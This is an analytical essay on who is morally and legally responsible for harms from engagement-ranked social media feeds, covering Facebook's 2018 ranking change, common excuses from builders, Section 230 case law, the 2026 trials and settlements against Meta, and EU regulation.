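In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz considers people whose contribution makes no difference to the outcome. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that the city would still have burned if any one of them had been absent. If people were accountable only for the difference they made, no crew would be accountable for the firestorm. Kutz concludes that people who intentionally take part in a group's project are accountable for what the group does.

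This covers an engineer who joins a team that exists to increase comments, but not a contractor who repairs the office lifts. But the engineer intends to increase comments, not to spread rumours, so how much blame they deserve still depends on what they could foresee.

Iris Marion Young argues that people can have a duty to help change unjust processes even if no one has done wrong. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat and can't find another she can afford near her job. The landlords, employers and other tenants have all acted lawfully, and mostly decently. Young calls this structural injustice, because many people's ordinary actions combine to put some people at risk of serious deprivation.

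An advertiser who buys space in a feed, or an engineer who maintains it, might have a duty to help without being to blame for any harm. Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to Young's book that if someone ignores such a duty for years, we can then blame them for ignoring it. By the same reasoning, someone who builds a feed can start out innocent and become blameworthy later.

### What builders have asked of one another

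Some of the people who built these products raised these questions early. Tristan Harris joined Google when it bought his company, and worked on its email service. In a talk published by Stanford University's entrepreneurship programme (STVP, 2024), he recalled that meetings covered details such as whether something should bounce when users scrolled, but nobody asked when email made people's lives better. He almost left, but in 2013 he wrote a slide presentation for his colleagues instead.

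Harris (2013), in *A Call to Minimize Distraction and Respect Users' Attention*, argued that a few designers at Google, Apple and Facebook had unprecedented influence over how millions of people spent their attention. He listed weaknesses that design can exploit, in answer to the objection that users make their own choices. For instance, someone notified about a tagged photograph seems to be deciding whether to see it, but may really be deciding whether to spend the next 20 minutes on Facebook. He proposed warning people about how much time they might spend and bundling notifications into digests. More than 1,500 employees joined a group supporting the idea.

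Nir Eyal, who taught designers to form habits in *Hooked*, also gave them an ethical test, which is to ask whether they would use the product themselves and whether it materially improves users' lives. He called a designer who answers yes to both a "facilitator" and one who answers no to both a "dealer". A designer who sincerely believes in the product can pass this test even if many users are miserable. Eyal later proposed a better one, the "regret test", in which designers ask whether people would still do what the designer wants if they knew everything the designer knows, and whether they would regret it. A company can check this by asking users. But both tests consider only the people who use the product, so neither protects anyone else it affects.

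Other builders defend their work. Antonio García Martínez, who worked on Facebook's advertising, told PBS that employees from senior managers to new recruits sincerely believed the company was a force for good. In an interview reproduced by The Verge Today, Nick Clegg compared engagement ranking to a newspaper choosing stories its readers will enjoy. He said Meta also surveys its users, and that it couldn't keep them for long by trying to make them scroll forever. Such beliefs reduce blame if they are sincere and reasonable, but people have to revise them when the evidence changes.

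### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

According to Deutsche Telekom, Mark Zuckerberg adopted Harris's campaign slogan, "time well spent", as a goal for Facebook in January 2018. The ranking change that followed is unusually well documented. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and disclosed them in 2021. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses such documents to reconstruct what happened.

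Zuckerberg said the feed would encourage "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and he expected time on Facebook to fall. Employees also discussed a less publicised commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined in 2017, and employees feared people would eventually leave. Metz, who saw internal documents for CNN, reports that the company settled on its plan quickly that December.

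The company measured success in points. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or message earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points for how closely the people were connected. Before those adjustments, a photograph with 200 likes and 3 significant comments would earn 290 points, while an argument with 20 likes and 30 significant comments would earn 920.

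The plan partly worked. Time on the site fell, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily Facebook users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful. But employees soon found serious problems. The table combines Hagey and Horwitz's account with details about emoji from Nieman Lab (2021) and *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.

| When | Warning or decision |
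|---|---|
| Before the problem appeared | An employee warns that rewarding emoji reactions could have bad side effects |
| Summer 2018 | Many users say in surveys that their feeds have got worse |
| Autumn 2018 | BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complains that its most divisive posts are going viral |
| April 2019 | Researchers report that European parties are posting more attacks; a data scientist proposes limiting posts that spread far beyond the author's own followers |
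| 2019 | Data scientists confirm the problem with emoji reactions |
| Spring 2020 | Facebook reduces the reward for expected resharing on civic and health posts |
| April 2020 | Anna Stepanov, who leads a team working on the problem, asks Zuckerberg to extend this to other posts |
| September 2020 | Emoji reactions now earn between 0 and 2 points |
| August 2021 | Facebook expands tests that give less weight to expected comments and shares on political posts |

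Peretti's example was a BuzzFeed list mocking white people, which had 16,000 comments, many attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If each comment had earned 30 points, together they would have counted the same as 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed was losing traffic and had its own reasons to complain, but Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from political parties. Spanish parties said they tried to avoid harsh attacks, but added that "you use what works".

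Zuckerberg was willing to test Stepanov's proposal but not to apply it broadly if it reduced interaction too much. She summarised his position for colleagues: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI was the company's abbreviation for meaningful social interactions.

Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change had not caused the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. That is true, but the employees had made a narrower claim. Brandon Silverman, whose monitoring tool Facebook had bought, told the BBC that critics were only saying the company contributed to polarisation, probably in ways it didn't have to. Canal Meio carried a reply from another spokesman, Drew Pusateri, who said Facebook had tested several versions before launch and kept refining the formula.

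On this record, the launch itself doesn't look very bad. The company had a plausible theory about well-being and accepted a fall in time spent, and its commercial motive doesn't make the theory insincere. Zuckerberg's refusal in April 2020 is harder to defend, because he relied on the points to reject a repair to the points system. He may have been trying to protect meaningful interaction, which the points were meant to measure, but his own researchers had already found that they also rewarded outrage.

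There is a limit to how much we can blame him, because Stepanov's note is a colleague's summary and may leave out some of his reasons. Nobody outside the company knows how much extra hostility the change caused, so we can blame him more confidently for how he treated a known risk than for any particular harm.

### "We did not know"

Ignorance fully excuses someone who took proper care to look for the harm and couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. Many early builders probably meet both conditions. Justin Rosenstein, who helped create Facebook's Like button, is among the engineers who have since turned against the technology. He said in The Guardian's *Our minds can be hijacked* (2018) that people very commonly build things with the best intentions and get unintended consequences.

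Sean Parker's 2017 remarks seem to rule out ignorance as an excuse for Facebook's founders. According to Axios' *Sean Parker unloads on Facebook*, he said that they were exploiting a psychological weakness, "understood this consciously" and "did it anyway". But he also doubted that he had understood the consequences of a network with a billion users. Parker stepped down as president in 2005, before Facebook had a News Feed or a Like button, so he may have known about the exploitation without foreseeing what ranking would do years later. That deserves some criticism, but less than knowingly causing the later harm.

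Harris's presentation made it harder for his colleagues to plead ignorance. It offered little proof of harm, and some of its claims were shaky, such as that people stop breathing when they read email, but it gave anyone who read it a reason to find out more. After 2019, the people who ran Facebook's ranking also had findings from the company's own researchers.

When people could have learned more, their ignorance reduces their blame only if the evidence was unclear. Zuckerberg testified in February 2026 that research had not shown that social media worsens young people's mental health (Daily Journal, *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*, 2026). Much of the research is weak, so he can reasonably dispute the size of that harm, but it would be harder for him to say that nobody had raised it. Lee (2026), in *'That's not what we're trying to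 do'*, reports that lawyers showed Zuckerberg messages about addictive use going back to 2008.

Ignorance does not excuse someone who arranges not to find out. ABC News' *Instagram executive takes the stand in Meta trial* (2026) reports that a lawyer asked Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, whether employees had kept research from him to reduce his legal exposure. Mosseri said this would surprise him and that he had never encouraged people to bring him less information. If employees did hide research without his knowledge, they deserve the blame for hiding it.

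Brian Boland, a former Facebook vice-president, testified that he told Zuckerberg about worrying data on the algorithms' effects and suggested investigating. He recalled Zuckerberg replying that he hoped there were still things Boland was proud of. Digitpatrox's *The executive that helped build Meta's ad machine* adds that Boland conceded he hadn't worked on youth safety. If Boland's account is right, Zuckerberg passed up a chance to learn more.

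### "Users chose it"

Users' choice to use a product fully excuses its makers when the users are adults who understand what it does, can easily stop using it, and don't harm anyone else. This excuses most thriller writers, for example. If users understand only part of what is happening or find it hard to stop, their choice only reduces the makers' blame. It doesn't excuse harm to outsiders, such as a restaurant owner harmed by other people's feeds, because they didn't choose the product.

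In court, Zuckerberg called time spent a proxy for whether people find the service valuable, since people do more of what is useful to them. The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, asked whether addiction could have the same effect. Zuckerberg said it could, but that he didn't think it applied here. Meta's own researchers had seen the problem with inferring value from use. According to an internal study that their former colleague Matt Motyl gave the BBC, outrage produces extra engagement, and the algorithms then treat that engagement as a sign that users want more outrage. Meta denies deliberately amplifying harmful content for money.

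Instagram's "take a break" reminder is a good test of the excuse, because it would have helped teenagers stop using the app. George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's well-being team, testified that the team wanted the reminder on by default for younger teenagers, because few people turn such features on themselves. He said managers refused because it would lower "core metrics", by which he meant how long and how often people used Meta's products. *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the reminder became the default for teenagers after Meta launched separate accounts for them in 2024.

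If Volichenko is right, the managers knew that the default would determine whether most teenagers kept scrolling, so they couldn't excuse themselves by saying that the teenagers had chosen to. Mosseri objected in court that the lawyers were focusing on one safety feature among many, which is fair as a comment on Meta's whole record but doesn't justify this decision. The jury never ruled on either account because Meta settled the case for $17 billion (Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

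### "A competitor would have done it"

People who use this excuse may mean either that the harm would have happened anyway or that restraint would have ruined the company.

Some evidence suggests that users would go elsewhere. In the 2020 trial by Allcott and colleagues, people who quit Facebook or Instagram spent most or all of the freed time on other apps. If those apps are just as harmful, one company's restraint may achieve much less than it seems to. However, these people were paid to leave altogether, and a company that makes its feed slightly less gripping won't necessarily drive anyone away.

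"A competitor would have done it anyway" is a poor excuse for causing harm, even if it is true. A shopkeeper who sells a knife to someone he knows is planning a murder is still to blame, even if the shop next door would have sold it. Competitors' likely behaviour matters more when a company is choosing between reforms, because it should prefer those whose benefits won't disappear when users switch to a competitor.

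The threat to the business can be real. Harris described an arms race in which successful products exploit people's weaknesses, so none can stop without risking its success. In February 2022 Meta's shares fell by about a quarter in a day, after it reported a fall in daily users and warned of competition from TikTok. But the cost of restraint depends on the particular change. Suppose the hypothetical platform that earns $100,000 a day has costs of $70,000, leaving a profit of $30,000. With invented costs for three reforms, its daily profit might be:

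| Reform | Only this platform changes | Its competitor changes too |
|---|---|---|
| Check posts that accuse a business before promoting them | $29,970 | $29,970 |
| Give replies to political posts less weight | $28,000 | $29,000 |
| Order the feed by time | −$5,000 | $10,000 |

All three reforms cost money, so a company that cares only about profit will refuse them. But competition rules out only the time-ordered feed, and only while the competitor keeps ranking its own feed. An executive can therefore cite competition as an excuse for refusing the time-ordered feed and still deserve blame for refusing the other two reforms.

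Competition fully excuses executives for not making a reform if making it alone would close the company and the same harm would continue elsewhere, provided the harm isn't too serious. A company that can survive only by exposing people to grave danger should close. Competition partly excuses executives if a worthwhile reform would cost a lot but the company would survive it. The excuse is much weaker if the executives who use it also lobby against a law that would bind their competitors too.

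Commercial pressure does not excuse a decision when the company could easily have afforded a safer one. Facebook made a profit of about $29 billion on revenue of $86 billion in 2020, so losing 1 per cent of revenue would have cut its profit by about 3 per cent. One former Meta engineer told the BBC that, as TikTok grew, managers stopped limiting some borderline posts in the hope of raising the next quarter's revenue by 2 or 3 per cent. Silverman recalled that safety teams struggled to get approval for a few extra staff while the team behind Reels, Instagram's answer to TikTok, got 700. If these accounts are accurate, the company could have been more careful but chose faster growth.

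Some companies can do more than others. Harris thought start-ups were too small to change the industry, but that Google could act because it set standards for millions of phones and made most of its money from search rather than from keeping people on a feed.

### "My part was small"

A small change by one engineer can have a large total effect. If a billion people use a feed for half an hour a day, a change that raises use by 0.1 per cent adds 500,000 hours every day. Few people in other jobs can affect so many others with an afternoon's work. The change can still look small to the engineer, who compares it with the whole system.

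The excuse works fully for someone whose work has little to do with the harm, or who had no reason to suspect it. It largely works for people who tried to prevent the harm and lost. Stepanov and Volichenko both worked for teams that proposed fixes, but neither had the power to approve them. The excuse also reduces blame for a junior engineer who has doubts but carries out a manager's decision, especially if losing the job would also mean losing a visa.

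The excuse of having had no choice fails for the people who make the decisions. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that "If Mark [Zuckerberg] makes something a priority, mountains move in months". Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial* (2026) also reports that Béjar conceded that Meta employed hundreds of people on safety and that he hadn't worked directly with Zuckerberg during his second period there. But Zuckerberg controls a majority of the company's votes, so he can't plausibly say that shareholders or colleagues left him no choice.

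Employees who object to a product have to decide whether to leave. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist offered a job developing chemical weapons. If he refuses, someone keener will take it and work faster. Williams used the case to argue that George's own commitments matter as well as the results. An engineer who thinks a feed is seriously harmful may have good reason to quit even though someone else will take over the work.

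Staying can be right too, if the engineer can get harmful changes delayed or safer ones approved. Boland says he gave up more than $10 million in unvested shares when he left, though he had already earned more than that at the company. Most employees can't afford to do the same, and we shouldn't demand it of them. But an engineer who stays for years to improve the product, and never objects to anything, can't use that aim as an excuse.

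## How have courts and regulators assigned responsibility?

Courts have mostly judged companies, and seldom the people who work for them. In the United States, the result usually depends on whether the plaintiff blames a user's post or the product's design for the harm. A federal law called Section 230 normally protects companies from claims about users' posts, but a jury may hear a claim about design. Engagement ranking is hard to classify because users write the posts and the company decides who sees them.

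### Posts and products

In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a libellous post, because Prodigy removed some other posts and so acted as a publisher. CompuServe, which didn't review its users' posts, had won a similar case in 1991. The two rulings gave companies a reason not to moderate. Congress responded with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), which forbids courts to treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. It also protects services that remove material in good faith.

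Judges have read the law broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user had posted fake advertisements for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran received death threats. A federal appeals court held that AOL wasn't liable, even though he had told it about the posts. The restaurant owner would probably lose a suit against the platform too, though she could sue the man who invented the rumour.

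Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act doesn't block claims about a product's design if they don't depend on treating the company as a publisher. Snapchat once had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photograph, and many users believed the app would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour. Three young men died in a crash at over 100 miles an hour, shortly after one of them opened the filter. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents of the victims sue, because Snap could have met its duty to make a reasonably safe product without changing anything its users posted.

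### Which side is ranking on?

For years most courts treated recommending a post as part of publishing it. The Supreme Court agreed to consider the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), then decided the case without answering it.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that limited platforms' power to remove or demote posts. The justices sent the cases back to the lower courts, but a majority said that compiling a feed according to a platform's own content standards is expression protected by the First Amendment, much like a newspaper editor's work. The majority did not decide whether the same protection covers feeds whose algorithms respond "solely to how users act online". An engagement-ranked feed comes close to that description, although most large platforms also remove or demote posts that break their rules.

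Eight weeks later a federal appeals court used *Moody* against a platform. Nylah Anderson was ten when TikTok put a video of the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint, on her main screen. She died trying it. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the court reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Section 230 protects a company only from liability for information that someone else provides.
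2. Under *Moody*, a platform that compiles a feed is engaging in its own expression.
3. TikTok's algorithm recommended the video to Anderson, who hadn't searched for it.
4. So the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, and Section 230 didn't protect it.

The weak point is the move from the second step to the fourth. Congress passed Section 230 to protect companies that make editorial choices, as Prodigy had. A feed could be a company's own expression under the First Amendment and still consist of information that other people provide. Another appeals court took the older view in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). The daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the killer. The judges held that arranging and sorting posts is part of publishing them. The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal, so the answer still depends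 partly on where in the country someone sues.

Judges have also disagreed about the same features. In 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in charge of the national litigation over teenagers' use of social media, ruled on the alleged defects one at a time. She allowed design claims about weak parental controls and accounts that are hard to delete. She held that Section 230 barred design claims about endless feeds, the lack of default time limits, and algorithms that promote addictive engagement, though plaintiffs could still argue that companies should have warned people. Carolyn Kuhl, the state judge in charge of similar cases in California, allowed a broader negligence claim, partly because the plaintiffs alleged that the features did harm regardless of which videos users watched.

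### Two verdicts in two days

On 24 March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act and set penalties of $375 million. The jurors had to decide whether Meta had misled the public about safety and whether its practices were "unconscionable". The Act's definition of "unconscionable" includes taking advantage of someone's lack of knowledge or experience to a grossly unfair degree, which is close to Allen Wood's account of wrongful exploitation. Much of the case concerned adults who used the platforms to find and sexually exploit children, so the verdict is weak evidence about ranking for engagement.

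The next day, Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and Google, which owns YouTube. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman whom the court called K.G.M., had started using YouTube at six. She said infinite scrolling, autoplay and algorithmic recommendations had made her use compulsive and contributed to her depression, anxiety and distress about her appearance. Meta blamed turmoil in her family. YouTube said it wasn't social media and hadn't designed its features to be addictive.

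The jurors had to decide whether each company had been negligent in designing or running its service, whether it should have warned users, and whether its failings were a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. Under California law, a substantial factor must contribute more than trivially to the harm but need not be the only cause. A juror could therefore believe everything Meta said about the family and still vote against the company. The jury did not have to settle the scientific dispute over whether social media harms teenagers in general.

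The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than repay a loss. Meta's share was 70 per cent, or $4.2 million, and Google's was $1.8 million. Judge Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July, and YouTube soon did the same. The appeal judges could still decide that Section 230 should have kept some or all of the case from the jury.

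### Meta's settlement with the states

The largest case ended in a settlement, without a verdict. A group of states began a federal trial against Meta on 18 August, alleging that it had designed features to make children use Instagram and Facebook compulsively and had misled the public about the risks. Meta settled eight days later. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) puts the payment at up to $17 billion over ten years and lists 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories as participants. Newsday (2026) puts the maximum at $18 billion. The federal judge approved the agreement with 29 of the states on the day Meta settled, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

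Florida stayed out, and so did New Mexico, which already had its verdict. Florida's attorney general called the money "peanuts", as Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states* reports. Spread evenly, $17 billion comes to $1.7 billion a year, or about 0.8 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The design terms may matter more to the company. The main ones apply to users under 18:

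| Feature | Term | How binding |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the service | Two hours a day | Default that only a parent can lift |
| Night use | None from midnight to 6 am | Default that only a parent can lift |
| Notifications | None from 10 pm to 7 am or in school hours | Default |
| Numbers of likes and reactions | Not shown | Ban |
| Filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | Not offered | Ban |
| Personalised feed | Teenagers may switch to a non-personalised one | Option |

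Meta must also check ages more carefully, respond to 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, and give an independent auditor wide access to its information.

Ranking is the least restricted item in the table. Only a few per cent of users on most platforms change such settings, so most teenagers will probably keep the personalised feed. The settlement limits how long Meta can hold their attention to two hours a day, but the company can still rank by engagement during that time.

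Another term ties part of Meta's payment to its competitors. News From The States reports that Meta will pay about $12.7 billion, plus another $5.3 billion only if TikTok and YouTube accept a one-hour daily limit, a night mode and age checks. Meta's own daily limit would then also fall to one hour. This gives the states a large financial reason to press Meta's competitors, and weakens the excuse that teenagers would just move to another app.

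The states also got the company to agree to terms that plaintiffs might not have won in court. Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over this trial, had held in 2023 that Section 230 barred private design claims based on the lack of default time limits and night-time blocks.

Meta's settlement with the states leaves in place thousands of suits by individuals and school districts. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, says in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that the underlying data practices also still need to be dealt with. This matters because recommender systems learn from such data.

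### The trial that didn't happen

Jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial began on 28 October, with Meta and Snap as the remaining defendants after TikTok and YouTube settled. Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026) reports that the two plaintiffs, a 16-year-old from Illinois and an 18-year-old from Mississippi, both said heavy use of Snapchat and other platforms had contributed to depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Meta settled on 30 October, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*, and Snap was completing its agreement on 2 November. The parties kept the terms secret, and no jury heard the evidence.

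The judge had chosen these two as bellwethers, test cases that help both sides estimate what the rest are worth. K.G.M.'s was the first, and in early November it was still the only one of the thousands of suits by young users and their families to have gone to trial. One verdict is a small sample for predicting the others, especially when the plaintiffs' ages, histories and families differ so much.

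### Are these really cases about speech?

Mike Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, asks readers to imagine an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommendations, but on which every post is a video of paint drying. Nobody would become addicted to it, he argues, so the content must cause the addiction, and plaintiffs are calling it "design" to get around Section 230. The law professor Eric Goldman similarly argues that a platform offers its users other people's posts, so its choices about how to arrange them are editorial decisions.

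If they are right, the consequences could reach well beyond Meta. A small forum might be unable to afford a trial over its design, even one it would win. Larger companies might remove lawful posts that could upset a jury, such as frank conversations among people recovering from eating disorders.

The paint example shows that boring content is harmless, but not that design makes no difference. Suppose one teenager loses the following amounts of sleep in a night:

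| | Paint drying | Gripping videos |
|---|---|---|
| Without autoplay | 0 minutes | 20 minutes |
| With autoplay | 0 minutes | 60 minutes |

Autoplay adds 40 minutes to her viewing, even though the gripping videos are the same in both rows. Those 40 minutes depend on both the videos and the feature, so it makes little sense to call only one of them the cause. A court could hold the company liable for the extra 40 minutes but not for the first 20.

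A better way to separate design from speech is to ask whether the company could remove the danger without considering what any post expresses. For example, it could switch off autoplay and leave every video available, or hold night-time notifications until morning. By contrast, the claim in *Anderson* that TikTok shouldn't have recommended a particular kind of video to a child may be justified, but it is clearly about content.

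Engagement ranking falls somewhere between. In the earlier example with three posts, lowering the weight on replies moved an angry political claim down and a holiday photograph up. The company can make that change without reading either post. But a jury may object to ranking by replies because of the political claims it promotes. Masnick and Goldman's objection is therefore strong against some legal claims about ranking but weak against those about autoplay or notifications.

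California took a narrower approach with a law that restricts personalised feeds for children unless a parent consents. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), a federal appeals court let most of the law stand for now. The judges thought an algorithm is likely to be protected speech if it promotes the platform's own message, but probably not if it only gives users what they seem to want. They blocked a rule requiring platforms to hide like counts from children by default, because it singled out particular speech. Meta has since agreed to hide them.

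That reasoning puts companies in an awkward position. A company claiming First Amendment protection has to say that its ranking expresses its own judgement about what people should see, but it would rather tell critics, such as those Nick Clegg was writing against, that the feed reflects what users choose. It can make each argument about different parts of the same feed, although the more a feed expresses the company's own editorial judgement, the harder it is to hold users responsible for it.

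### How the law helped to build the market

Newman, a law professor, surveys American law on contract, property, privacy, tax and competition, and argues that it has steered business into attention markets and favoured a few large firms within them. He disputes the idea that these markets developed by themselves, which companies sometimes assume when they treat liability as an intrusion. By one estimate he cites, American adults spent more than 700 billion hours in attention markets in 2016.

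His main illustration is YouTube. Courts have repeatedly enforced its one-sided terms of service against artists and other creators who challenged them, partly on the ground that Google provides the service for free. Yet the same judges recognise a bargain between the two sides, which implies that YouTube gets something in return. Competition regulators let Google buy YouTube in 2006 without conditions, and later let it use its dominant search engine to steer people there, which left creators who disliked the terms with fewer alternatives. Contract law and competition law each helped the company, although no single judge or official chose the combined result.

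A pattern of benefits doesn't show that anybody intended it. Courts enforce standard terms for gyms and airlines too, so part of what Newman describes may be a general preference for businesses over their customers. But he needs to show only that different rules would have produced a different market, and he makes a good case for that. If he is right, executives can't claim that market forces made ranking for engagement inevitable. Legislators and judges share some responsibility for the market, though that doesn't make managers any less to blame.

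Unlike the philosophers who defend a right to attention, Newman argues against basing reform mainly on private rights over attention. One weakness of an individual right is that people could sign it away in terms of service, which courts readily enforce. His proposals include the taxes that economists have suggested and hard limits on how much attention companies may extract. The two-hour limit in Meta's settlement resembles such a cap, but it covers only teenagers, and their parents can lift it.

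### Europe regulates the risk

K.G.M. had to prove that two companies had injured her, but under the European Union's Digital Services Act a regulator can act without proving that anyone has been injured. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including those to elections, children and people's mental well-being. They must consider how their recommender systems contribute to these risks and take reasonable measures to reduce the risks. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, which for Meta in 2025 would have been about $12 billion.

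The Act also requires platforms to explain the main factors in their ranking, and the largest must offer at least one feed that doesn't use profiling. Meta offered such a feed, but its apps switched back to the personalised one when users closed and reopened them. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, and in October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to respect its Dutch users' choice.

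The Commission's first success against addictive design concerned TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded people with points for watching videos. The Commission opened a case in April 2024, and by August TikTok had promised to withdraw the rewards scheme from the EU permanently. In February 2026, in a broader case about the main app, the Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommender broke the Act. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time children spent on the app at night, and that users could easily dismiss its reminders to stop. The Commission thought TikTok might have to change the basic design of its service, including the recommender. TikTok rejected the findings as false, and it can respond to them before the Commission makes a decision.

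This approach suits harms that are spread thinly over millions of people, none of whom could prove much harm in court. It also places the first duty to investigate on the company, which has the data. But a company that assesses its own risks has reasons to understate them. Enforcement has also been slow, with two years passing between the opening of the main TikTok case and the preliminary finding. The free-speech objection applies in Europe too. "Systemic risk" includes harm to public debate, and officials could use such a vague phrase to press companies into hiding lawful criticism.

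The Commission also plans a Digital Fairness Act, which would extend consumer law to addictive design and manipulative interfaces. The Commission consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member governments would still have to approve any text, so for now the Commission's cases rest mainly on the Digital Services Act.

Age limits instead make companies responsible for keeping young people off their platforms. Since December 2025, Australia has required platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from holding accounts. It penalises companies that fail to do so, not children or parents. A company can meet this duty without improving the feed for its remaining users.

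The restaurant owner gets only a little more help in Europe. If she tells a platform that a post is unlawful, the platform must act promptly or risk losing its protection from liability. But only people who use the service have the Act's right to seek compensation for breaches, so if she has never joined, she would have to rely on national law. The best-known cases about design in both places concern harm to users, and American law is least helpful to outsiders, even though they have the clearest moral complaint.

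### Liability and blame

Legal negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable person or company would take. It does not require anyone to have intended the harm or even noticed it. In a civil case, jurors need only think the claim more likely true than not. A jury can therefore find a company negligent even if its staff were decent people who sincerely misjudged a risk.

Punitive damages are closer to a judgement of blame. California allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety. The jurors awarded K.G.M. $3 million on this ground, condemning how Meta and Google had behaved. If the award is upheld on appeal, it will be much better evidence of moral fault than the $3 million in compensation.

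A ruling on a company's liability still won't show which people were at fault. In 2024 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed claims that Mark Zuckerberg was personally liable for hiding risks from users. She held that his control of the company wasn't enough without evidence that he took part in the alleged concealment. Her decision doesn't answer the moral criticism of his reported refusal to extend a ranking reform in April 2020.

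A settlement is weaker evidence than a verdict, because innocent companies settle too. Suppose a company faces 10,000 suits and believes that nine in ten are baseless. If it expects to lose the other thousand at $6 million each, it expects to pay $6 billion, so settling all the suits for somewhat less makes commercial sense. The size of a settlement therefore depends on how juries might rule as well as on what the company did. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Dan Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement* (2026) states that Meta knew what its products were doing to children's mental health. The claim may be true, but the department was a party to the case, and the settlement meant that no jury would decide the question.

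Legal immunity doesn't show that a company did nothing wrong, either. AOL won its case against Zeran because Congress had barred courts from treating online services as the publishers of their users' posts, so the judges did not need to decide whether the company had treated him decently.

The testimony may be more useful than the verdict for making a moral judgement. Much of what outsiders know about Meta's "take a break" reminder, and about the warnings Brian Boland says he gave Zuckerberg, comes from sworn testimony. Meta and Snap's settlement during jury selection in Los Angeles got the plaintiffs their money sooner but kept the public from hearing what the witnesses would have said.
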